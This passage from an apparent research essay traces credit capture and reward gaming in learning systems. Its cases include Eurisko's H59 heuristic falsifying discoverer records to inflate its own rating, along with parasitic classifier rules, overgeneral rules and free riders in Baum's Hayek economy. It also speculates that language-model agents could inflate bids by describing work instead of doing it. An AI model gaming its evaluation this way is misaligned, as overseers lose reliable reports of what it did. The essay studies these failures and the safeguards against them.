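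Lenat's group caught H59 because its rating was so high that they wanted to know why. A rule that put its name on only one in five good conjectures would have had a respectable rating and given nobody a reason to look. Every rule was readable, but people used the ratings to decide which ones to read.

### The protected meta-level

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly difficult to prevent. A check could compare the list of discoverers with the rules that did the work and remove any names that did not belong, but in Eurisko it would have been ordinary code, to which the heuristics had full access. A heuristic might delete or alter the check during an unrelated experiment. Rules that benefited from its absence would then rise in the ratings, and nothing would prompt the program to restore the check.

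This is an argument about what could happen to any safeguard. Lenat does not describe the safeguards his group considered or report that a heuristic ever disabled one. His group eventually settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

That solution conflicted with the program's design, which left even the control loops open to rewriting. After H59, Lenat had to bar heuristics from changing some of the code.

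Lenat does not say which parts of the system were protected. H59 had left the scoring formula unchanged but written a false entry in a record that the formula used, so locking the formula alone would have left H59's rating at 999. To prevent this, the protected code would have had to write the list of discoverers itself. Recording which rules had run would not have been enough, since H59 did run each time, just after the real discoverer. The protected code would have needed to record which rule created the conjecture, and then decide how much credit to give the rules whose earlier work had led to it. The paper reports no further case of a rule taking credit for another rule's discovery, but it also gives no test of the new arrangement.

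### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat calls the case he describes after H59 even stranger. During what he describes as a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko chose to delete, which ended the problem.

The heuristic probably overgeneralized from good evidence, since most of the rules Eurisko wrote were poor, including most of the variants of H1 in the March log. The heuristic resembles the sweeping rules that followed the failure of H12′, but Eurisko applied those only some of the time while it tested them, whereas deletion allows little further testing.

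The outcome depended on order because the rule applied to itself. Eurisko had written the rule, so the rule was on its own list. Suppose the program deletes machine-made heuristics one at a time in random order, and stops when the rule is gone because nothing now calls for more deletions. If there are *n* machine-made heuristics, counting the rule itself, the average number of others lost is

$$\frac{n-1}{2}$$

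With the 11 valuable heuristics that Eurisko found in mathematics and this one, *n* is 12, and on average the program would lose between five and six of the others. If the rule came up first, nothing else would go. If it came up last, Eurisko would lose everything it had learned about heuristics and return to the set that people had typed in. (This assumes that the program consulted the rule again before each deletion. Had it drawn up the full list at the start and worked through it, deleting the rule early would have saved nothing.)

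If the rule had lasted, it would have been an extreme case of standard drift, because it judged heuristics by who had written them, while Eurisko's other rules judged them by their results. It did not last because it met its own standard for deletion. With a small change, such as an exception for itself or a record naming Lenat as its creator, it would have survived and kept deleting heuristics. Eurisko edited both conditions and records at random, so it could have made either change, and Lenat was right to call the outcome lucky.

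### Failures of other kinds

Eurisko went wrong in other ways that had nothing to do with its ratings favoring the wrong thing.

Some damage came from a Eurisko heuristic that recommended replacing one Lisp function with another if the second was faster and could often do the same job. The replacements caused bugs in the cases where it could not. For example, EQUAL tests whether two lists have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory, so the two give different answers for separate copies of one list. Similarly, APPEND joins two lists by making a copy, while NCONC saves time by attaching the second list to the end of the first, but this also changes the first list for any other part of the program that uses it.

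Eurisko then defined the set of things that could be EQUAL without being EQ, and took everything outside that set. These turned out to be what Lisp programmers call atoms, the symbols and other basic items that make up lists. Eurisko began to overwrite data attached to atoms, which the rest of the system relied on, so it could destroy its own environment. The aim was still faster code that worked, and the new code failed by that standard. Eurisko learned from the failures by defining a category of fast but dangerous functions, and Lenat thought this category was useful for Lisp programmers.

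Bugs always followed when Eurisko rewrote its own control code, and these also had an ordinary cause. Lenat blames the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of models of learning. A buggy loop does not select for a new goal. A successful rewrite would have been more worrying, because it could have changed what the program selected for without any visible failure.

Eurisko's use of loopholes in Traveller was not a failure from Lenat's point of view, because he wanted its fleet to win. In the final of the 1981 tournament, he told his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, it could leave only its small, unhittable ship at the front, withdraw the others for repair and in effect restart the battle, repeating this until it was winning. The game's designers had not intended their rules to allow this. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered, and the organizers later banned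 the repair of damaged ships. H59 was different because it exploited a gap between Lenat's own scoring and what he wanted from it.

### How reliable the record is

The accounts of H59 and the rule against machine-made rules come from two short paragraphs by Eurisko's creator. White_Flame, who found the lost code, notes that few people saw AM and Eurisko firsthand and that technical details of the implementation were carefully kept out of the papers about them.

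Later retellings have added to the story. In the Eurisko entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that one heuristic inserted its name as the creator of other useful heuristics so that the program would use it more often. Lenat wrote about conjectures, not heuristics, and did not describe the effect on how often H59 ran. The entry also places the episode in the preparations for Traveller, whereas Lenat includes it in his account of Eurisko's work on heuristics. These small changes make H59 look more like a parasite spreading through a population of rules than Lenat's account supports.

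AM had already raised doubts about how well Lenat's publications matched his programs. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as a case study of a wider problem. They argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and that other people could not build on such work. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques somewhat obscure. They complained that a reader of Lenat's thesis could not tell what had produced AM's discoveries, though they did not accuse him of inventing them.

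Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, before the criticism appeared in print. He accepted its moral and regretted only that his program had been the example. He admitted that the thesis was sloppy in places, but added that his critics had correctly guessed the answer to each puzzle it left them. He insisted that he had described AM's control structure accurately, and said he had not explained the rules in enough detail. The program often combined several of the thesis's 243 rules into one large block of code, so by another count AM had about 150 rules.

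*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's reply, came straight after the criticism in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. (A five-page conference version, Lenat and Brown (1983), had appeared a year earlier.) Lenat and Brown turned from the details of the code to the reasons for its success. They argued that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of its discoveries lies. The word "appear" in the title is a partial concession. If small changes to Lisp code often produce good mathematics, some of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to Lisp and some to the people who recognized the results as mathematics.

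This does more to explain why AM worked than to answer the complaint about reporting, because readers still cannot check which rule did what. For H59, the missing details are the most important ones, since the story is about which rule did what and how the program recorded it. The dispute suggests that Lenat described his programs as neater than they were, so the outline of the story is more reliable than its exact mechanism, but it gives no reason to think that he made H59 up.

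Researchers also disagreed about whether Lenat had followed up his results properly. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because it behaved in new and interesting ways, but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies to understand why it succeeded and failed. Kenneth Haase, then a student at MIT, thought Lenat had followed up unusually well, since most AI projects ended after a handful of examples and Lenat had spent years studying why AM declined. Haase then attempted a follow-up himself.

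### What Haase learned from rebuilding the program

Haase called his version Cyrano. He had read the published reports, talked with Lenat and spent some hours with Eurisko at Xerox PARC, where Lenat ran it. The first prototype followed Lenat's descriptions closely and copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation. Haase (1986) reports in *Discovery Systems* that it duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This is the best independent evidence from the period that programs of this design could do much of what Lenat said. But it concerns AM's results in mathematics, and Haase does not mention H59 or credit capture.

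Haase wanted to know why such programs stop making discoveries. A discovery program uses its current concepts to form new ones, so whatever its concept-forming part produces must also be usable as its input. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a later paper with the same main title, calls this requirement "closure". When it isn't met, the program gets stuck at one level.

Haase's main example is an AM heuristic called CANONIZE, which led from sets to numbers. It took two tests, *p* and a more general test *r*, and looked for a function *f* such that

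$$r(x, y) \iff p\big(f(x), f(y)\big)$$

In AM, *p* tested whether two lists were equal and *r* tested whether they had the same size. CANONIZE found a function that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. The lists (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T), so lists of the same size became equal. Lenat named these lists of Ts "numbers", and nearly all of AM's significant discoveries followed from them.

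CANONIZE never worked again. It could recognize only a few ways of altering lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and a list of identical Ts had no structure for it to use. AM also never recorded that it had sorted lists into classes by size, a concept it could have built on. Lenat supplied that idea when he chose the name.

Lenat had expected meta-heuristics to repair problems like this as they arose. Haase thought this plan had partly failed, because Eurisko could tell whether its representation was still suitable only from the overall performance of the heuristics that used it. Haase was discussing concepts, but Eurisko had to judge its rules, its vocabulary and its own revisions by records of performance, and H59 had falsified those records.

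Cyrano reduced this dependence in one respect. To test a conjectured regularity, it defined a set of test cases and a set of confirming cases, then checked whether every known test case was also a confirming case. To check that doubling preserves order, for example, the program would collect pairs of numbers in which the first is smaller and see whether it was still smaller after both were doubled. One counterexample was enough to reject a conjecture, whichever heuristic had proposed it. Haase also dropped numerical task priorities and had Cyrano work through groups of related tasks. But the design still called for the program to revise its heuristics according to their performance, so it would still need a way to decide which heuristic deserved credit for a result.

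Haase did not get far enough in these papers to test that part. In 1987 he wrote that Cyrano had not yet advanced enough to show how to choose among possible new abstractions. He completed his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (Haase, 1990), at MIT under Marvin Minsky. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO* found almost no other follow-up to Eurisko and noted that Yudkowsky disputes Haase's claim to have improved on it.

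### Testing H59 with the recovered code

No one appears to have reproduced H59 since the code came to light. seveno4 published a running copy of Lenat's program with instructions for loading it, starting it and controlling how much it prints, but the instructions do not mention H59. *What people are saying*, a page kept by the Medley Interlisp project, describes a video demonstration of the program running, but not an attempt to recreate the episode.

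If a long run of the recovered Eurisko never produced a rule like H59, that would be only weak evidence that Lenat's version never did. The program made many of its changes at random, and its code was changing quickly. By 29 March 1981, nine days after the log discussed above, it also used Worth to choose which slots to alter, and it destroyed new units whose defining slots matched those of an existing unit. Lenat later worked at Xerox PARC in a saved memory image that has probably not survived, so the version that produced H59 may be lost.

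A more practical experiment is to write H59 by hand, as a rule in the recovered program that adds its own name to the list of creditors of every highly rated conjecture. If the rule's Worth rose toward 1000, this would confirm that the scoring had the weakness Lenat described and show how many points each added credit was worth. It would not show that Eurisko found the weakness without help, and the evidence for that is still Lenat's paragraph.

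## Classifier systems and the Hayek machine, where rules earn credit from one another

H59's rating rose because a rule in Eurisko could write to the records that determined credit. In the 1970s John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed a type of learning program in which no rule can edit its own score. Rules give credit to one another for the chance to act, and fixed code makes the transfers. The terms "bidding" and "paying" refer to arithmetic on stored numbers. Holland and Judith Reitman built the first such program in 1978. These programs are called learning classifier systems, and each rule is called a classifier.

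### The bucket brigade

In 1991, Frey and Slate tested a Holland-style system on sorting 20,000 patterns into 26 categories. They describe one part that matches rules against the current situation, another that adjusts each rule's strength according to its results, and a third that makes new rules.

Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a short string in which 1 means yes, 0 means no and # matches either. Suppose a simulated animal has three sensors, which report whether an object is near, whether it is moving and whether it is large. The rule "1#0 → chase" fires when a small object is near, moving or not. A rule can also post a message, in the same format as the sensor readings, that other rules can respond to on the next step. This lets a chain of rules carry out a plan in which only the last action earns a reward.

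The strength of a rule does the job that Worth did in Eurisko. When several rules match, each makes a bid proportional to its strength, and high bidders get to act. A rule that acts gives up its bid, which goes to the rules whose messages triggered it. Holland named this procedure the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire, because the reward at the end of a chain moves back one rule at a time. In a simple version, the strength of a rule *i* that has just acted changes as follows:

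$$S_i(t+1) = S_i(t) - \beta S_i(t) + R_i(t) + \frac{B_{\text{next}}}{m}$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the strength of rule *i* at time *t*, β is a small fraction such as 0.1, and β*S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the rule's bid. *R<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is any reward from outside. *B*<sub>next</sub> is the bid of the rule that acts next in response to *i*'s message, and *m* is the number of rules that posted such a message and so share the payment.

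If a rule earns *P* on average each time it acts, its strength stops changing when it pays out as much as it takes in, which happens at the strength *S*\* where

$$\beta S^* = P$$

So a rule's bid settles at its average income. To favor specific rules, Holland also multiplied each bid by the rule's specificity, the share of its condition that is not #. This has less effect than it seems to, because a general rule with the same income builds up more strength until its bid matches that income.

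A genetic algorithm creates new rules. It picks strong rules as parents, cuts their strings at the same point, swaps the ends and occasionally changes a symbol at random. The offspring replace weak rules. Strength therefore determines both which rule acts now and which rules have descendants, so a rule with undeserved strength is more likely to act and to reproduce.

A classifier system can change much less about itself than Eurisko could. The genetic algorithm rewrites the rules, but the code that calculates strengths and bids stays fixed, and no rule can edit it. The evaluator is therefore protected by the definition given at the start, but rules still gained strength without helping the system.

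### Long chains and parasites

The bucket brigade is slow to reward the early steps of a plan. Suppose ten rules act in sequence, all starting with a strength of zero, and the last one receives a reward of 100. With β at 0.1, the last rule has a strength of 100 after the first run. On the second run it passes 10 to the ninth rule, on the third run the ninth rule passes 1 to the eighth, and so on. The first rule receives nothing until the tenth run, when it gets 0.0000001. It receives more on later runs, but in the meantime the genetic algorithm may delete it because it has almost no strength.

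Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg published a critical review of classifier systems in 1989. Baum and Durdanovic cite it in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) and write that the systems could rarely keep a stable chain more than a few rules long. Practical results disappointed other researchers too, and interest in Holland's full design declined.

Parasitic rules make the problem worse. Suppose rule X posts a message that rule Y needs, and Y bids 60, so X's own bid settles at 60. A new rule, Z, then starts posting the same message in the same situation. Z contributes nothing, because Y would have acted anyway, but it takes half of Y's payment, so X's bid falls to 30. A competing rule that collects a small reward of 40 and leads to nothing further can now outbid X, which breaks the chain even though X is as useful as before.

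These figures are only illustrative. Z has captured credit, as H59 did, but by being active at the right time rather than by editing a record. Baum and Durdanovic describe a more general version of this fault. In Holland's design, many rules are active at once and usually share any reward, so no rule clearly owns it. A rule can therefore profit from being active at the moment of reward even if its action makes the system perform worse. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture, and together they ruin it.

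In the example, everything Y paid went to X or Z, and no credit was created. Credit was also conserved in the version of the H59 illustration in which two listed rules split the points. Conserving credit does not by itself prevent free riding, because the program also needs a way to decide which rules are entitled to the payment.

### Overgeneral rules

An overgeneral rule applies in some situations where its action is right and in others where it is wrong. For example, a program might encounter two states, A and B, equally often. Action 1 earns 1,000 in A and nothing in B. The right choice in B is action 2, which earns 200.

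| Rule | Income in A | Income in B | Average income, and so its settled bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do action 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| In B, do action 2 | does not apply | 200 | 200 |

In state B the general rule bids 500 and the correct rule bids 200, so the program takes the worthless action. The program earns an average of 500 per step when the general rule controls both states, but would earn 600 if the correct rule acted in B. The general rule's high income in A makes up for its mistakes in B. With β at 0.1, its strength settles at 5,000 and the correct rule's at 2,000. A genetic algorithm that chooses parents in proportion to strength will therefore breed from the general rule two and a half times as often, which lets the fault survive later rounds of revision.

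A precise rule for A, "In A, do action 1", could solve the problem if only the winner of a contest earns anything. It would bid 1,000 and take over in A. The general rule would then act only in B, where it earns nothing, and its bid would fall below 200 after nine more turns. But the genetic algorithm first has to produce the precise rule. Many later systems also update every rule that recommended the chosen action, not just the winner, so the general rule would keep earning 1,000 in A without winning there.

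Kovacs, Worthy and Spears, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, call such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems. They work out the minimal conditions for these rules and show that they depend on the reward function. The two-state example makes the dependence easy to see. If the program is in state A for a fraction *q* of the time, and the right actions earn *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the overgeneral rule outbids the correct one in B when

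$$q \, r_A > r_B$$

This can never happen if all correct actions earn the same reward, because *q* is less than 1. It requires a biased reward function, which gives larger rewards for correct actions in some states than in others.

A designer could avoid that bias in a task where each action gets its own reward, but Kovacs's *Strength or Accuracy?* shows that it is almost unavoidable in all but trivial tasks with several steps. In a maze with a reward of 1,000 at the exit, where each extra step reduces the value of a position by 10%, the right move is worth 1,000 one step from the exit and about 387 ten steps away. A rule "always go left" might be right one step from the exit but wrong ten steps away, where it adds a step in the wrong direction and a step back. It would earn 1,000 in the first position and about 314 in the second, and its average of 657 is well above the 387 earned by the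 correct rule at the far point. The bias comes from discounting by distance, even though the designer rewarded only reaching the exit.

The designed objective was to take the best action in each state, but rules gained strength from high average income over all the states where they applied. Selection keeps an overgeneral rule because its average is high. The rule is a fixed pair of condition and action, and no component in these examples looks for a way to raise its strength.

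### XCS and breeding by accuracy

Wilson's solution, published in 1995, was to stop using one number for two jobs. In his XCS (the name comes from "eXtended Classifier System"), each rule stores a prediction of the payoff for its action, *p*, and an estimate of how far off the prediction usually is, ε. When a payoff *P* arrives, the program updates both:

$$p \leftarrow p + \beta (P - p), \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta \big( |P - p| - \varepsilon \big)$$

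The program uses the predictions to choose actions and the errors to decide which rules to breed. In a widely used version, a rule whose error is below a threshold ε<sub>0</sub> has an accuracy of 1, and above the threshold its accuracy falls steeply:

$$\kappa = \alpha \left( \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0} \right)^{-\nu}$$

Typical settings are 0.1 for α and 5 for ν. A rule's fitness depends on its accuracy compared with that of the other rules that recommend the same action in the same situation.

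In the two-state example, XCS would record the following:

| Rule | Predicted payoff | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always do action 1 | 500 | 500 |
| In A, do action 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| In B, do action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In B, do action 2 | 200 | 0 |

The overgeneral rule has the worst error of the four, so it loses its advantage in breeding. The rule "in B, do action 1" specifies a useless action, but XCS keeps it because its prediction of zero is exactly right. The three accurate rules make the choice in B easy, since action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 200. Storing accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones takes more memory.

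XCS also removes the parasites of the earlier example. It has no message list, and rules do not divide a payoff among themselves. Each rule that recommended the chosen action updates its own prediction toward the same payoff, so an idle duplicate takes no credit from the rule it copies.

XCS has a weakness too, because it can favor overgeneral rules for reproduction when payoffs vary more in some states than in others. Kovacs (2004) found this in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* by designing tasks to defeat XCS. He calls these rules fit overgenerals and distinguishes them from strong overgenerals, which have high strength. Strong overgenerals are fit in a strength-based version of XCS that he used for comparison, but not in XCS itself.

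For example, suppose action 1 always earns a reward of 300 in state A, but in state B it earns either 0 or 400 with equal probability. The best prediction for B alone is 200, which is always wrong by 200. A rule that covers both states predicts 250 and is wrong by only 125 on average, because its errors in A are small. By the formula above, its accuracy is about ten times that of the rule for B alone, so it can displace that rule. Now suppose action 2 always earns 225 in B. Action 2 is better there because action 1 averages only 200, but a program that relies on the general rule's prediction of 250 will choose action 1.

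Kovacs concludes that strength-based systems and XCS each have a weakness. The weakness of strength-based systems is more common, because any task with several steps tends to have the bias that hurts them, and *Strength or Accuracy?* concludes that breeding by accuracy has significant advantages. The remaining fault in XCS has the same form as the one it replaced. A low measured error usually indicates a rule that describes its situations correctly, but it can also indicate a rule that averages noisy cases with quiet ones.

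### An economy in which one agent owns everything

XCS dealt with these problems by giving up the market, since its predictions are not money that rules can pass to one another. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, kept the market and made its laws stricter. He named his program Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. According to Baum, the price mechanism had three effects: prices came to estimate the future reward from using a given agent, the agent with the highest estimate acted next, and a new agent could enter if and only if its expected value exceeded that of its direct competitors.

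An agent here is a small program with a wealth, a number that starts with what its creator gave it. Baum and Durdanovic describe the third version, Hayek3, in which the program runs a series of auctions for control of the whole task:

1. Each agent simulates what it would do in the current situation and returns a number, which works as an estimate of how valuable the resulting situation would be.
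2. The agent bids that number, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder wins.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions.
4. The winner collects any reward from the task, along with the winning bid in the next auction.

Only the current owner can act, earn the reward or sell. It can keep ownership by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays the bid to itself.

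Agents with more than ten times the standard starting capital create mutated copies of themselves. The creator gives the copy its starting capital and afterwards receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. Each agent pays a tiny tax for every instruction it runs, which discourages slow programs. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns what is left to the creator.

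The rules are based on principles that Mark Miller and Eric Drexler set out for computational markets in 1988. Everything belongs to some agent, all transactions are voluntary, and what one agent pays, another receives. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable deals under these rules, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system. Agents that make bad deals lose their money and disappear. Baum and Durdanovic name Eurisko and Holland's classifier systems as systems that did not enforce property rights.

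### Stacking blocks

The main test was a version of Blocks World, an old problem in AI. The first of four stacks is a pattern of *n* colored blocks that the program cannot move, and the other three hold another *n* blocks in the same mix of colors. The program has to rebuild the pattern on the second stack by moving one block at a time, then declare that it has finished. It earns *n* if the copy is right and nothing otherwise. With only three stacks to work on, it often has to move many blocks aside to reach the one it needs, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

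Training began with one-block problems, and the problems grew as the program improved. In most runs agents could use a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the second stack already match the pattern. Baum and Durdanovic also tested other learning methods:

| Method | Height of the stacks it learned to copy |
|---|---|
| Hayek3 with NumCorrect | 100 blocks almost every time; almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run |
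| Hayek3 without NumCorrect | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek3 when it worked out NumCorrect for itself | 20 blocks after a week of computing |
| Neural network with NumCorrect | 8 blocks, then its performance collapsed |
| Neural network without NumCorrect | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block stacks |

The neural networks had an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters told them when they had finished. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, used the same programming language as Hayek3 but had no market. The gap is probably too large for ordinary differences in tuning to explain, though the same two researchers built Hayek3 and ran its competitors. The run in the third row was the slowest because its agents had to evolve NumCorrect as a long loop instead of being given it as a single instruction. An instruction that randomly runs one of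 two pieces of code helped them evolve the full function in smaller steps.

The population in successful runs contained a thousand or more agents of three recognizable types. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of shuffling blocks and adding some to the copy. "Closers" declared the problem finished. Each agent bid roughly *A* × NumCorrect + *B*, where *A* and *B* were nearly constant for that agent. Cleaners had a higher *B* than stackers, so they won the bidding while NumCorrect was low, and stackers took over as it rose. On large problems hundreds of agents acted in turn with the only reward coming at the end, whereas Holland's systems could seldom sustain sequences of more than a few agents.

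Each agent simulated only its own sequence of moves, but the auction compared hundreds of simulated results and chose the one with the highest bid. People wrote this search procedure by hand, as in the designs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, and the program learned the values that the procedure used.

### What happened without the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the economy with relaxed rules. In one set of runs, they changed only how auctions were decided, choosing each winner at random with odds proportional to the bids, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

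Choosing the winner at random did so much damage because it let agents profit without doing anything. Under the normal rules, an idle agent that buys the world, does nothing and sells it again cannot profit. If the best bid from the other agents is 10, it must pay more than 10 to win, and the others will still offer only 10 in the next auction because nothing has changed. With a random winner, the idle agent can bid 2, win about one time in six, and sell the same situation to the useful agent for 10, gaining 8. The previous owner, which had brought about a situation worth 10, receives only 2.

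This is credit capture again, and the loss of property rights makes it possible. Under the normal rules, the previous owner could have kept the world by bidding more than 2, but the random draw forces a sale at a low price. Money is conserved throughout, so this experiment is good evidence that conserving money does not prevent credit capture without property rights.

In other runs, money entered the economy from outside, for example because new agents arrived with free funds. Agents then prospered by collecting this money, and cooperation on the task disappeared. An agent that learned which situations newcomers overpay for could profit without the reward for stacking blocks. Bugs in the code also created money more than once, with the same result.

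Too little money also causes failure. When the tax rose above about 0.00001 per instruction, the economy lost money faster than the agents could earn it, and the population fell back to essentially random programs. The tax itself slightly violates conservation of money, and the economy worked despite this only because the tax was tiny.

The six-block limit is the only number Baum and Durdanovic give for these failures; they describe the rest in words. They report that runs varied considerably and that each took a day or more. But the failures were immediate and total, and they happened as the theory predicted, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

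### Whether profit follows reward

The accounting part of Baum and Durdanovic's claim can be checked with simple algebra. Call the winning bid in auction *t* *b<sub>t</sub>* and the reward that follows it *r<sub>t</sub>*. The winner's profit is what it receives minus what it paid:

$$\pi_t = r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$$

Add up the profits over all *T* auctions in one problem, and every bid except the first appears once as a payment and once as income. There is no sale after the last auction, so

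$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - b_1$$

The first bid has no previous owner to receive it, and Hayek3's code removes it from the economy. The agents as a group can therefore gain only from the reward.

A solution from another experiment shows the sums at work. Rush Hour is a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid to let one marked car out. Hayek solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the commercial set in one run or another, and nine in its best single run. Genetic programming solved none. On puzzle 20, which paid a reward of 13, four agents took part:

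| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |
| All four | | | 6.251 |

A1198 won two auctions in a row, so it paid its second bid, 13.853, to itself. Its total profit, before taxes and payments to creators, was the reward of 13 minus its first bid of 6.749.

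The algebra covers the group, but the claim is about each new agent, so the assumption of profitable deals matters here. Suppose one agent can lead to a situation really worth 9, and another to one worth 5. If a new agent would pay 12 for the second situation, the second agent can outbid the first and still profit. The system's reward falls by 4. The new agent loses 7 and disappears at once, because its wealth is now below its starting capital. An older agent with savings could repeat the mistake for much longer, and others could profit from it. A1198 overpaid on puzzle 20 but survived because it made money on other puzzles.

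The market aligns profit with reward to the extent that bids are accurate. Competition makes bids more accurate over time, but this process never finishes because new agents keep arriving. In the block-stacking runs, new agents often caused failures, and the average payoff stayed below what the population could earn when the experimenters stopped creating agents.

A helpful agent can also fail to make a profit. An agent stays solvent only if the agents that follow it bid more, on average, than it did. People who write rules by hand tend to give an exception a high priority, so that it overrides the general rule and then hands control back. In a market with fixed bids, such an exception has to outbid the general rule and then sell control back to it for less, so it goes broke however useful it is. Baum and Durdanovic say this is one reason the first version of Hayek needed extra rewards for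 partial progress to solve large block problems. Agents in Hayek3 calculate their bids from the current situation, which reduces the problem.

Even a perfect market would only align agents with the reward that the experimenters defined. In some runs with Rubik's cube, Hayek earned a reward for partial progress, such as the number of squares that were the right color when it stopped. It learned to improve a scrambled cube by about 20 of the 54 squares and then stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic attribute this to the difficulty of finding long move sequences that keep earlier gains, which is a limit of the search. But the economy also paid agents well for leaving the cube unsolved, and conservation of money could not correct this outer alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term.

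The safeguard also depends on code that agents can't change. Hayek's agents can grab blocks, drop them and declare the problem finished, but no instruction lets them change their wealth or the auction. If agents could edit the accounts, as Eurisko's rules could, creating money would be the easiest way to gain wealth, and the accidental bugs show how quickly a population would find it.

### Paying agents for the agents they create

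Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version closer to Eurisko's meta-heuristics, in which some agents wrote new agents or modified existing ones instead of bidding. These agents earned a share of the profits made by the agents they created, and by any agents those created in turn. If an agent came from modifying another agent's code, the owners of the original code received part of the payment.

Eurisko seems to have rewarded H1 as soon as it created a new rule, but Hayek's creators earned nothing until a descendant made a profit. Hayek removed a creator that had lost its money and had no surviving offspring. This scheme doesn't reward creators for the number of offspring they produce, but it takes longer to show whether a creator is useful.

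The creators did learn something, since after a week the system performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced each new agent with a random mutation. But matching patterns in other agents' code took so much computing that the full system did no better than the simple one without creators. The researchers called the result mixed and thought the method was probably not yet practical.

### Markets of language-model agents

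*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies the design to language models. All the agents share one model whose weights do not change, and they differ only in their prompts. One part of the prompt determines when an agent can act, and another determines what it does. Each agent also has a bid and wealth, as in Hayek. Auctions determine actions and assign credit during a task, and the program changes the population between tasks. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an account of the project from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports tests with 10 to 17 agents. On a set of mathematics problems, a group built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% correct.

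That gain in performance could occur even if some wealthy agents were free riders. A more direct test would use Baum and Durdanovic's controls, in which researchers choose winners at random or give new agents free money, and check whether the group's accuracy collapses as Hayek's did. Unlike Hayek's agents, prompted agents can also write text that other agents read, so an agent might raise the next bid by describing its work well instead of doing it well.

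## Self-modification that must be justified by reward or by proof

Classifier systems and Hayek divided reward among many rules or agents, which allowed free riders. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed methods that evaluate each change to a program by its effect on the whole program. The success-story algorithm tries a change and keeps it only while reward comes in faster than before the change. The Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it will increase expected reward. Slides from a later talk by Schmidhuber (2017) cover both methods by describing a framework in which only useful self-modifications "are executed or survive".

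### What Schmidhuber took from Eurisko

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich was about learning how to learn. In the abstract, which Langdon reprints in a bibliography of genetic programming, Schmidhuber names Eurisko, Haase's Cyrano, neural networks and genetic algorithms among his sources of ideas. He argues that a few algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning, so a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Improving the strategies is also a problem, so this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Like Lenat, Schmidhuber proposed applying an initial set of strategies to themselves.

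He added that such a system needs evolutionary pressure to make it organize itself to suit its environment. In Eurisko, Lenat himself supplied some of this pressure. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) say in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* that Lenat's approach needed a person to step in occasionally and define which concepts were interesting.

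The thesis contained two kinds of design. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes one as genetic programming applied to itself. The system bred programs, then better methods for breeding programs, and so on for further levels. The other was an economy that extended Holland's, in which agents could create and connect other agents and assign them credit. Total credit stayed constant apart from outside reward and consumption, a rule also used in Baum's Hayek nine years later. According to the abstract, the experiments showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and the computers available were too weak to make them likely.

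### Keeping a change only while reward speeds up

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, replaced the general idea of evolutionary pressure with a definite test. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible by the end of its single life. Each self-modification is scored by the average reward per unit of time since it began. A modification counts as useful as long as its score is higher than the learner's lifetime average and the scores of all earlier modifications still in force. Time spent learning is included, so a slow learning method has to increase reward enough to make up for the time it uses.

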